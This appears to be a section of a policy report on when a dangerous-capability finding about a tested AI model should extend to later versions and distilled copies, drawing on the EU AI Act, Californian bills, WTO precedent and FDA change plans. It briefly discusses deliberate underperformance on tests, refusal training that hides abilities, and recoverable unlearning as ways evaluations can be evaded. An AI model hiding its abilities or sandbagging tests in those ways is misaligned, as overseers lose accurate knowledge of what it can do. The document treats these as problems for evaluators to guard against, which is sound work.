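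Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the Act should apply to a third party that significantly changes a model from before August 2025, at least for the modified version. However, it expects questions about how this would work in practice.

### Updated model reports under the Code of Practice

Companies can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment and send the AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable. During and after development, the signatory also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a change in who can use the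 model.

Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include changes to the model's abilities through further post-training, new tools or more compute when answering. Changes in how people use the model, serious incidents and better evaluation methods can also require an update. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model.

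These conditions cover much of what this report calls the configuration. Giving GPT-6 Astra a harness with better memory raised its score by 37 points without changing its weights, so a similar change could require a new report even though it would not cross any compute threshold. A signatory must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies.

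One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have reached the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full assessment, and the signatory must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
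- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The signatory knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, its developer can also skip some of the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. The developer makes the comparison, and the AI Office can challenge it.

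Of the current rules, this one comes closest to specifying when an old assessment still holds for a new model. However, its lightweight benchmarks may be too short or too easy to reveal a new ability in long hacking tasks. Small increases could also add up. If a developer treated a 2-point increase as negligible and used each approved version as the reference for the next, five releases could raise the score by 10 points. Comparing every version with the first reference would prevent this.

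### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, border control or medical devices. The rules apply to the whole system, not just the model inside it. Before selling such a system, the provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", the system legally counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

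Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. The provider normally decides whether a change qualifies, but market surveillance authorities can dispute that decision.

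Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. The article requires that compliance "is affected". A cautious provider would follow the recital's broader wording, but one that wanted to avoid a new assessment would cite the article.

Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance, including changes to systems that keep learning after release. The exemption works if someone can predict the effects of an update. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) report that they know of no technique for limiting in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear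 soon. They also note that a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the half of the definition that concerns intended purpose can't apply to it.

The rules are not yet in force. As Mayer Brown reports, an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Under Recital 177, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The same test determines whether an old system falls under the Act and whether a new one needs reassessment, so providers have two reasons to describe their updates as minor.

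### Ferrario's criterion for two systems

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that the Act has a test for whether one system remains the same over time (diachronic identity) but none for whether two systems that exist at the same time are the same (synchronic identity). For AI inside regulated products, the Act mostly leaves this to sector laws. Medical device law, for example, lets a manufacturer use clinical data from an "equivalent" device. No such law covers stand-alone systems.

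He gives the example of two airports that want to buy face-recognition systems from one vendor. The systems use the same open-source models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs more. The buyers consider them the same product because passengers have to queue anyway, so the extra speed makes little difference. The vendor disagrees. Whether two systems count as the same also matters after an accident. An authority that orders a company to withdraw a faulty system has to decide whether the order covers a version that a reseller offers under another name.

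Ferrario's solution adapts a philosophical theory of artefacts by Carrara and Vermaas, who identify an object by what its makers designed it to do and by the context in which it is supposed to work. For AI systems he uses three elements:

- The function is what the designers built the system to do. For most high-risk systems, Ferrario equates it with the Act's intended purpose.
- The trustworthiness profile lists the requirements for working properly, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, and how to measure each.
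- The trustworthiness level combines those measurements into one result at a given time.

Two systems are the same at time t if all three match, and a system persists from one time to another if all three stay the same. To allow for small variations, Ferrario suggests dividing the possible results into a few bands and counting only a move between bands as a change of level.

An auditor would compare the purposes, then the profiles, then the current levels, stopping at the first mismatch and recording where it occurred. If everything matches, the auditor records which evidence carries over, for how long, and what would require another check. This procedure is the most useful part of the proposal, because anyone who claims that two systems are the same must define the scope of that claim.

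The criterion has several weaknesses as a test of sameness. In the airport case, the answer depends on whether the profile includes speed, and the provider may write the profile. Ferrario accepts that designers will choose different measures and weightings, and wants them to declare and justify those choices. A combined level can also hide a dangerous difference. A system that scores 90 for accuracy and 70 for safety has the same average as one that scores 70 for accuracy and 90 for safety.

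A language model's function does little to distinguish it from other models. Ferrario describes ChatGPT's core function as generating text from prompts, which is equally true of every rival chatbot. He therefore recommends also documenting the roles people give a system, but a general-purpose model has too many roles to list.

The criterion is also circular in practice. An auditor can apply the third step only after measuring both systems, so the criterion can't replace those measurements. Other evidence can carry over from the first system, such as documentation or a repair that worked. Even then, two systems with no shared code could match on every measurement and fail in different ways. Ferrario presents the criterion as a conceptual aid for auditors rather than a validated procedure, and it is reasonable to use it that way.

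### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues start from what a modified model does, regardless of who modified it or how much compute the modification used. They propose two direct measures of change but set no threshold for either, because they regard the threshold as a policy choice.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer a measure that compares capability profiles. The tester estimates each model's level in four broad areas and adds up the absolute differences. Suppose one modified version improves by two points in one area, and another improves by half a point in all four. Both are at a distance of 2 from the original. If the tester took only the largest difference, the distances would be 2 and 0.5. They prefer the sum because it reflects change across all the areas, which suits the question of whether a general-purpose model has become a new one. The sum is less suitable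 for detecting a jump in one dangerous ability.

The other measure compares the two models' answers question by question. It is called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement) and corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they instead give the same answer to 85% of the questions, κ is about 0.57. If they gave the same answer to every question, κ would be 1. The full version of κ uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options instead of just its final choice.

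The two measures can disagree. A model may answer many questions differently while keeping the same overall ability, or answer all the easy ones as before but start to succeed on hard ones. CAPA results also depend heavily on the choice of questions, though a tester can look for changes in one field by choosing questions from it.

Because direct testing is expensive, the study also considers proxies such as the amount of fine-tuning data or compute. Experiments would first have to show that these proxies predict changes in behaviour. The one-third criterion is such a proxy, and the Commission defends it by saying that it expects this much training to produce a significant change. Even if that is correct, it doesn't rule out a significant change from less training.

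### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

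The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial enough to require a new report. Each developer therefore writes the test and is the first to apply it, and the state's attorney general can sue over violations. This allows the test to change as the technology does, but two companies could treat identical updates differently. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with little compute is generally not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the compute the firm itself used.

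California's SB 53 has no special rule for distillation, so a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had such a rule, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model cost more than $5 million in compute. It defined distillation as supervised training of a smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", without specifying how similar. New York has since amended the Act to bring it closer to SB 53, so the 2025 wording is no longer current. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

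Even a $5 million limit would miss many distilled models. The 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in the earlier example would take about 1,300 hours on one H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second. At $3 an hour, that would cost roughly $4,000. Buying 10 billion tokens of answers at $10 per million would add $100,000.

SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with copies more fully. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with post-training changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. A fine-tuned copy was also a derivative if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the fine-tuning used at least that many operations and cost more than $10 million, the copy counted as a new covered model.

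This made the original developer partly responsible for what others did with copies of its model, which was one of the main objections to the bill. The definition was based on the weights, so it would have covered a cheap fine-tune that removed refusals, but not a new model trained only on the original's answers, since that is not a copy.

### Compute limits in a draft treaty

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Without the separate post-training limit, a party could keep improving an existing model with runs that were each below the general limit.

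Under limits on runs, an inspector needs to know only how much compute a run used, not whether the result is the same model. But the inspector still has to decide what counts as one run. Twelve post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each would total more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The distillation example also uses only about one-fiftieth of the compute in the post-training limit, so that limit alone wouldn't ban it. A treaty meant to stop distillation would have to restrict the practice itself or control access to the teacher model's answers.

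### Compute, lineage, function and capability compared

The rules use four kinds of evidence, and some combine them. The table assumes that K-3 and K-4 share K-base as their parent.

| Basis of the test | Examples | K-3 and K-4 | Distilled model | Change handled badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | One-third criterion, SB 53, MIRI's draft | Depends on how much further training K-4 had | Usually too little compute to count | A cheap change that adds or unlocks a dangerous ability |
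| Lineage | EU lifecycle test, SB 1047 | Same model under the EU test | Not a copy of K-3 | Heavy later training under the EU test, distillation under SB 1047 |
| Function | Intended purpose under Article 3(23), first step of Ferrario's criterion | Same general function | Same general function | Any change in the ability of a general-purpose model |
| Measured capability or behaviour | "Similarly safe or safer" models, Pacchiardi and colleagues' measures | Different as tested, by 17 points | Depends on the chosen threshold and the sampling error | An ability that the tests miss or the model conceals |

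Compute is the easiest criterion to apply, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Lineage is harder to verify but doesn't depend on how well a model performs on a particular day. Both can give a clear answer that has little to do with danger. Measured capability is much closer to what a capability treaty would regulate, but someone has to test every version, and a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

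The tests can also be combined. Under the Code of Practice, a developer can use compute or a stage of training to decide when to run a light test, and the result can lead to a full assessment. A simple trigger like this will miss some changes, so it works best alongside triggers that don't depend on compute, such as a new tool, a removed filter or a serious incident.

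## Deciding whether a finding covers later and derived models

K-3 solved 58% of the treaty's tasks, but its developer never released it. The public uses K-4, and anyone can download the distilled model. A finding limited to K-3 would restrict a model that hardly anybody uses, while one that covered every related model would restrict some that lack the ability. The treaty's drafters therefore have to decide which models a finding covers, and who has to prove what when evidence is missing.

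### Four rules of extension

The narrowest rule limits a finding to the tested checkpoint. Under this rule, the body never claims more than it measured, and a hash identifies the file the finding concerns. But a developer can escape the finding by running one more training step, which changes the hash within seconds or minutes. The test of K-3 took five days, so a developer could always replace the model before the body finished testing it.

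A descent rule extends the finding to every model made from the tested weights. A developer can't avoid it by renaming, compressing or lightly retraining a model, and a body with access to both sets of weights can prove the relationship with a known false-alarm rate. But descent is only a rough guide to ability. The rule would cover a copy of K-3 cut down until it could barely write code, but would miss a distilled model with most of K-3's hacking skill, because that model wasn't made from K-3's weights.

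Under a rebuttable presumption, the finding covers descendants until the developer shows that a particular one lacks the ability. The developer has the weights and the training logs, so it can usually produce the evidence far more easily than the body can. Deciding what counts as a rebuttal is difficult, because the tasks are sealed, so the developer can't run the test itself, and a low score may reflect refusals instead of inability. The presumption could also be hard on small firms, and a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model to summarise medical notes might have to arrange a hacking test.

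A same-test rule covers any model that reaches the threshold on the same test, whatever its ancestry. This is closest to the purpose of a capability treaty, and it would cover a dangerous model trained from scratch. However, it doesn't really extend the March finding, since the body has to test every model afresh. If a model runs on the developer's servers, each test also gives the developer a chance to record the tasks and train its next model on them.

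A single score can also stay the same while something important changes. Ferrario describes a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight for about a month during a disease outbreak. Its accuracy remains stable, but its explanations become useless in conversations with patients' families, and many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. A same-test rule based on accuracy would treat the system as unchanged. Similarly, K-4 could score the same on the sealed tasks but have learned a kind of attack that they don't include.

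### Positive and negative findings

It is reasonable to extend positive findings further than negative ones. K-3's 116 solved tasks show that its weights, with the recorded tools and budget, can produce working attacks. Later evidence can't overturn that unless the test was unsound. A score below the threshold shows much less, because a better prompt or more reasoning might have raised it.

A positive finding is more likely than a negative one to hold for later versions of a model. Refusal training and filters added after a test can hide an ability that the weights retain, so a positive finding about the weights often still holds. Further training can add an ability, so even a modest update may invalidate a negative finding.

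The test configuration limits how far positive and negative findings extend, but in opposite directions. The body tested K-3 with 5 million tokens per task. Its positive finding should extend to services that allow at least as many tokens and the same tools, but not automatically to a chat app that allows 20,000. A negative finding should extend only to services that allow no more tokens and no better tools. If the treaty regulates weights instead of services, the chat app's limit doesn't help the developer, because whoever holds the weights can choose the token budget.

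The two possible errors also have different consequences. If the body wrongly presumes that a descendant has the ability, the developer has to submit it for a test, whereas wrongly presuming that it lacks the ability may leave a dangerous model in use. But keeping a harmless model off the market for a year also does harm, and a rival government might welcome the delay. The body should therefore have a deadline for testing any model that a developer submits, after which the presumption lapses.

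### How descendants lose abilities

Compression can drop a derived model below a threshold that its source crossed. In one of the 8-bit comparisons described earlier, Llama-3-8B lost about a quarter of its mathematics score. The same proportional loss would take K-3 from 58% to about 43%. Most careful conversions lose far less, so until someone tests a compressed copy, it seems reasonable to presume that it keeps the ability.

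Presuming that a finding also covers distilled models is harder to justify. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 kept between 36% and 91% of R1's mathematics score. If a firm trained a model on K-3's answers, that is a good reason to test the model soon, but we can't infer from this how much ability the model acquired.

A developer may also train a model to lose particular knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Reliable unlearning would be a good reason to exclude the resulting model from the finding, but so far the knowledge has often been easy to recover. Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, took a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge and restored most of it by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained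 models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

Compression can also restore unlearned knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that models that had undergone unlearning with methods designed to preserve their general usefulness retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and 83% after conversion to 4 bits. A plausible explanation is that unlearning changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original weights.

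The effect of removing dangerous text before pre-training seems to last longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered such text out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But a developer who does this starts again from random weights, so the new model isn't derived from the tested one and the finding doesn't cover it in the first place.

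These experiments used small models and mainly tested knowledge of facts. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which a developer would not want to remove, so hacking ability may be harder to unlearn. A developer that relies on unlearning should have to show that the ability stays low after a fixed amount of retraining.

### Facchini's repeated audit

Evidence about how long a finding remains accurate is scarce. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides some from a bias audit run three times, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Models from five providers read a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name and university varied. Each run combined 36 names, two levels of university prestige and three countries into 216 profiles, and presented each profile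 25 times. The three runs used 248,400 calls in total.

Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available in the same way a year later. It offered more money to founders from elite universities both times, but the premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, about four fifths of its original size. A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38. The prompts in the two September audits were byte-for-byte identical, so a change of wording can't explain the drop.

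Whether the drop is statistically significant depends on the unit of analysis. When each call is counted separately, the p-value is 0.029 after correction for nine comparisons. But the calls used only 36 names, and when Facchini grouped them by name, the corrected p-value was 0.585. A joint test of all nine effects, also grouped by name, did show a changed pattern (p = 0.005). So something probably changed behind the fixed model name, although the smaller elite premium alone is weak evidence of it. There is no record of which model served the 2025 responses, so we can't tell whether OpenAI changed the weights, the filters or the serving software.

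In September 2026 the successor models also favoured elite founders, by between 0.34 standard deviations for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.77 for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek's older model had funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and had given them €30,435 more when it funded them. V4 funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have concluded that most of the bias had gone.

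Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring". Under this theory, how long an audit remains useful depends on whether the measured property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation answerable for the system controls changes to it. The elite premium appeared in every model tested, and the providers controlled the changes. In such cases, the bias persists, but evidence about a particular model goes out of date, and the model's answers don't show when. Auditors can respond by testing successive models in the class, and regulators can require providers to keep versions stable and identify the version in every response.

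Facchini formed the theory after collecting the data from both September audits, so those results are consistent with it but don't independently confirm it. Three of the four successors were tested a year after their predecessors, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a new model from other changes during the year.

A result about bias may not carry over to dangerous capabilities. The elite premium probably comes from attitudes in text that all the providers train on. The ability to write attacks depends much more on a model's size and specialised training, so it can be strong in one model and absent from another in the same class. Developers also work to improve programming skill, whereas presumably none tries to increase the elite premium. A successor is therefore more likely to be better at hacking than its predecessor than to stay at the same level.

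Another difference is that the treaty sets a threshold. If K-3's success rate fell by a fifth, from 58% to 46%, it would be below the treaty's limit, whereas a bias that shrank by a fifth would still be a bias. A model also shows bias in its ordinary answers, but it may refuse a hacking task that it could complete.

Facchini argues that whoever claims an audit is still valid should have to prove it. This rule is sensible when a developer relies on an old negative finding. It works badly for positive findings, because a developer could cancel one just by updating the model, leaving the body to prove everything again.

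### Compliance panels at the World Trade Organization

Governments have argued for decades about whether a new trade measure is an old one in another form. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) rules against a measure, the losing country has to make its rules comply. Under Article 21.5 of the WTO's dispute procedure, a panel can then examine "measures taken to comply". The panel normally has the same members as the original one and 90 days to report, compared with six to nine months for a new case.

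A country might try to keep a measure out of this review, as Australia did in a dispute with Canada over salmon. After losing, Australia lifted its import ban in July 1999 but tightened quarantine requirements for several species of fish, according to DFAT's *Australia measures affecting importation of salmon*. The state of Tasmania introduced its own ban shortly after the federal government announced its steps to comply. Australia argued that the state ban was not a measure taken to comply. The panel examined it anyway, because it came fairly soon after the ruling and was another quarantine measure against the same Canadian salmon.

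In a dispute over automotive leather, Australia withdrew an illegal grant from one company and, at the same time, gave a related company a loan on non-commercial terms. The loan was conditional on repayment of the grant. Australia argued that the loan was separate, but the panel found that its timing and nature linked it too closely to the repayment.

In a later case about American duties on Canadian lumber, the WTO Appellate Body (2005) upheld a panel's decision to examine part of a routine duty review. The United States had issued a revised calculation to comply with an earlier ruling. Ten days after the revision took effect, the review replaced the revised rate with a new one. The United States objected that the review had begun eight months before the ruling and followed separate procedures. The Appellate Body found that these facts did not outweigh the links between the revision and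 the review, which concerned the same product and used the same disputed method. But the panel could examine only the part of the review that used this method.

The WTO Appellate Body said that a panel may need to compare the timing, nature and effects of the measures. The losing country's description is relevant but not conclusive, and the complaining country can't decide the matter alone either. A measure doesn't come under review merely because it has "some connection" with the earlier one. Turner points out in *The Scope of Compliance Proceedings Under the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding* that a narrow remit makes it especially easy to admit too much or to exclude claims that the panel exists to hear.

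Under this approach, K-4 would probably be close enough to K-3 to belong in the same review. The same developer made it by continuing the same line of training and released it to the public two months after the test, and the two models are similar. The distilled model belongs less clearly, because another firm made it. The Tasmanian ban suggests that having a different author isn't decisive, but Australia was responsible for the actions of its own state. If the two firms are in different countries, the body would need a separate case against the second country.

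A close link only allows the WTO panel to examine a measure quickly, and the panel still has to decide whether the measure breaks the rules. This suggests that a capability treaty should use descent and timing to decide which models the original testers examine next, without treating every model they examine as dangerous.

### Changes agreed in advance

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different method for medical devices that contain AI, in which a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Congress created a legal basis for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024.

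A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining an image-reading program on scans from another type of machine. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, including the pass marks. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make any of those changes that meet their pass marks without a new application. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

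A treaty body could agree on a similar plan with the developer of a model below the threshold. The developer might promise to make monthly updates to the model's languages and writing style, without adding tools or increasing the reasoning budget. After each update, the developer would run the model on practice tasks as hard as the sealed ones. If the model solved too many, the treaty body would test it before release.

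The practice set has to be fairly large for a model near the threshold. Suppose it has 50 tasks and the body steps in when a model solves 20 or more. This check would miss a dangerous model with a true success rate of 50% about 6% of the time, which may be acceptable. But it would also flag a model at K-4's level of 41% after about six updates in ten. With 200 tasks and a limit of 90, it would miss the dangerous model about 7% of the time and flag the one at K-4's level only about one time in seven.

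The FDA's method also suits programs with one narrow purpose, such as finding tumours in scans. The effects of updating a language model are as hard to predict under this method as under the AI Act's exemption for planned changes, so a treaty plan should never approve an update solely because the developer calls it minor. The plan also needs inspections, because a developer could deliberately weaken the model's performance on the practice tasks to avoid a full test.

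### Triggers for a new evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague phrases such as "material change" in AI law with triggers that don't require anyone to predict the effect of an update.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
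| Drift | A change in the behavioural fingerprint beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, filter, tool, routing rule, tokenizer, retrieval system or reasoning budget | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider knows when it has changed a tool or a filter. It also covers changes that leave the weights untouched, a category much current regulation neglects. But disclosure alone is not enough for some of these changes. Astra's score rose by 37 points with a different harness, so a treaty body should require at least a short test when a developer adds a tool, improves the model's memory or raises its reasoning budget.

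The capability trigger is partly circular, because someone has to measure the model's ability in order to tell whether it has changed enough to need a new measurement. A short screening test can make this practical, but the 200 sealed tasks reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. As with the Code of Practice's reference models, the body should compare every version with the one it originally tested, so that small increases can't add up unnoticed.

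The drift trigger has the opposite problem, because fingerprints can detect changes that have no effect on ability. Updating the documentation is enough for most of them. For a treaty body, drift would be most useful as a check on whether developers disclose changes. If a fingerprint changed clearly and the developer had reported nothing, the body could demand the service records and test the model.

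The table's components don't include the weights themselves. A fine-tuned replacement would need a new evaluation only if its behaviour or ability had visibly changed, so a treaty should also make any further training of a covered model a trigger. Abraham and Bucknall give their numerical limits only as illustrations, and they too recommend keeping prompts secret or changing them, since providers could optimise for known ones. They leave open-weight models for future work, so their triggers wouldn't cover the distilled model in the K-3 case, whose maker no longer controls the copies.

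A body that monitors a model through its API also has to watch for the model's withdrawal. Facchini found that OpenAI gave three months' notice before the planned shutdown of gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, although it had promised six in its general policy. Mistral also gave three months instead of six for one model. When a provider announces a withdrawal, the body should decide whether to test or preserve the model.

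### Missing evidence and adverse inference

Each rule assumes that the body can examine the relevant model. If the developer has deleted K-3, nobody can repeat the test or compare K-3's weights with K-4's. The body can still rely on the March finding if its own staff ran the test and kept the logs, but it will have trouble proving descent unless the developer has kept K-base or another checkpoint from the same run.

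When a developer refuses access to K-4, the body can test the public service but can't separate the effects of the weights from those of the filters. The presumption rule handles this best, because a developer that refuses access fails to rebut the presumption. Under the same-test rule, the developer could benefit from refusing, since the only available score would come from the filtered service.

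The Grok case of late 2025 is harder because, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, nobody has publicly identified either the faulty version or the corrected one. A finding therefore couldn't name a checkpoint or use a descent rule to cover models derived from it. The European Commission opened its proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, so it didn't have to identify a particular set of weights first. A treaty body could similarly make a finding about "the service available under this name between these dates". The developer would then have to show when the fault ended and which change ended it.

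When evidence is missing, courts sometimes draw an adverse inference, concluding that the evidence would have harmed the party that withheld it. This is fair only if the party probably had the evidence and knew it had to produce it, and if the inference fits the other evidence. If a developer deleted an old checkpoint under its normal storage policy before anyone raised a dispute, the body should not infer guilt from the deletion.

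International courts have been cautious. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain had to prove that Albania was responsible for mines in Albanian waters, where Britain couldn't freely gather evidence. The International Court of Justice therefore allowed Britain to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. But when Britain refused to produce naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the Court did not infer from the refusal that the orders contradicted the actual events.

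A tribunal with the power to draw an adverse inference may choose not to use it. In *Canada – Aircraft*, a 1999 WTO case, Canada similarly withheld details of the financing for an aircraft sale. The Appellate Body confirmed that panels may draw adverse inferences and indicated that it might have drawn one itself, but it left in place the panel's decision not to draw one.

The parties to an AI treaty are governments, but companies hold the evidence, so a government may honestly be unable to produce a checkpoint that a company has deleted. The treaty should therefore require each government to make its developers preserve specified files, so that the government is at least responsible if a developer fails to.

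Even a justified inference doesn't establish a capability score. If K-4's log showed only ten refused or blocked attempts, solving all ten would bring its total to 92. The body could criticise the developer for withholding the unfiltered model, but it couldn't reasonably infer that K-4 would solve 100 tasks without evidence of deliberate failure.

### The decision on K-4 and the distilled model

The table applies each rule to the results so far. It assumes that the developer made K-4 by training K-3 further.

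| Rule | K-4, 82 of 200 with filters | Distilled model, 94 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested checkpoint only | Not covered | Not covered |
| All descendants | Covered | Not covered, because it inherited no weights from K-3 |
| Presumption for descendants | Covered until the developer rebuts the presumption | Not covered |
| Same test | Not covered as served, and undecided for the weights | Not shown to have reached the threshold |

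The most defensible choice is to presume that a finding covers a model's descendants and to apply the same-test rule to everything else. K-4's developer then cannot avoid the finding by making a small update, but can still show that the update removed the ability. The distilled model gets its own test, because its connection with K-3 is a poor guide to how much it learned.

K-4's score of 41% would rebut the presumption if the body had tested its weights without filters or refusal training, because the 95% interval, 34% to 48%, is entirely below 50%. The body tested the filtered service, so the score doesn't establish what the weights can do. For a rebuttal on 200 tasks, the body could require that the model complete no more than 86, the highest score whose 95% interval stays below 50%. A model with a true success rate of 50% would meet that standard by chance less than 3% of the time, while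 one with a true rate of 40% would meet it about 83% of the time. Most developers whose models have a true rate of 40% or lower would therefore succeed on the first attempt.

The log might make another test unnecessary. K-4 solved 82 tasks, so if no more than four of its failures involved a refusal or a block, solving those too would still bring its score to no more than 86. The body could then accept the existing result, provided that the test used K-3's reasoning budget and tools and showed no sign of deliberate failure. If five or more failures involved a refusal or a block, the developer should supply a version of K-4 without refusal training. Until it does, the finding covers K-4's weights. A separate provision would have to cover whether the filtered service is safe enough for the public.

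The developer might say that it trained K-4 from K-base rather than from K-3. The two models would then be siblings, and a weight comparison couldn't disprove the claim. The body should treat related models as descendants unless the developer produces dated checkpoints that show a separate line of training. If K-4 did branch off earlier, K-3's hacking ability may have come from training that K-4 never received, so the body should test K-4 without presuming that the finding covers it.

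The distilled model completed 94 of the 200 tasks (47%), and the threshold is 100. If the treaty refers only to those tasks, the model is below the threshold, although repeated runs might give a different result. If the tasks represent a wider ability, the result remains inconclusive. The body should record that it hasn't shown the distilled model to be above the threshold, and continue testing with new tasks. It should act quickly, because people can download more copies in the meantime. A later positive finding could stop companies from hosting the model, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

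### A scope clause for the K-3 finding

The following clause puts this decision into practice. It treats the 200 tasks as a sample of a wider ability.

1. **Tested model.** The Body finds that the weights with root hash 7c1e…b904, in the configuration described in Annex A, reached the capability threshold during the test of 9 to 13 March.

2. **Descendants.** The Body presumes that this finding applies to any model that anyone makes from those weights by further training, merging or compression. It treats a model with related weights as a descendant unless dated checkpoints show that the model came from a separate line of training.

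3. **Rebuttal.** The presumption ends for a particular model if that model solves no more than 86 of 200 new sealed tasks. The Body runs this test without filters or refusal training, with at least the tools and reasoning budget in Annex A, and after a successful positive control. If the developer relies on unlearning, the model must also meet this limit after the retraining described in Annex B.

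4. **Time and attempts.** The Body completes the test within 60 days of receiving the model and everything needed to run it. If it misses this deadline, the presumption lapses until it has a result. A developer may submit no more than two versions of a model in any 12 months.

5. **Distilled models.** The presumption doesn't apply to a model trained only on the tested model's outputs. The maker must notify the Body of such training and submit the model for testing before release.

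6. **Negative findings.** A finding that a model is below the threshold applies only to the tested weights, with no better tools and no larger reasoning budget than in the test. It lapses after any further training outside an agreed change plan, and in any case after six months.

7. **Missing evidence.** If a developer deletes or withholds a file that it has a duty to preserve, it can't use the absence of that file to rebut the presumption. The Body may draw a further adverse inference only if other evidence supports it.

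Without the limit on attempts, a developer could keep submitting slightly different versions until one passed by luck. If five versions each had a true success rate of 50% and the Body used a fresh sample of tasks for each, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one passed. With two versions, the chance is between 5% and 6%. The six-month limit on negative findings is harder to justify with numbers. It balances the cost of repeating tests against how quickly better tools and prompting can reveal abilities that an earlier test missed.
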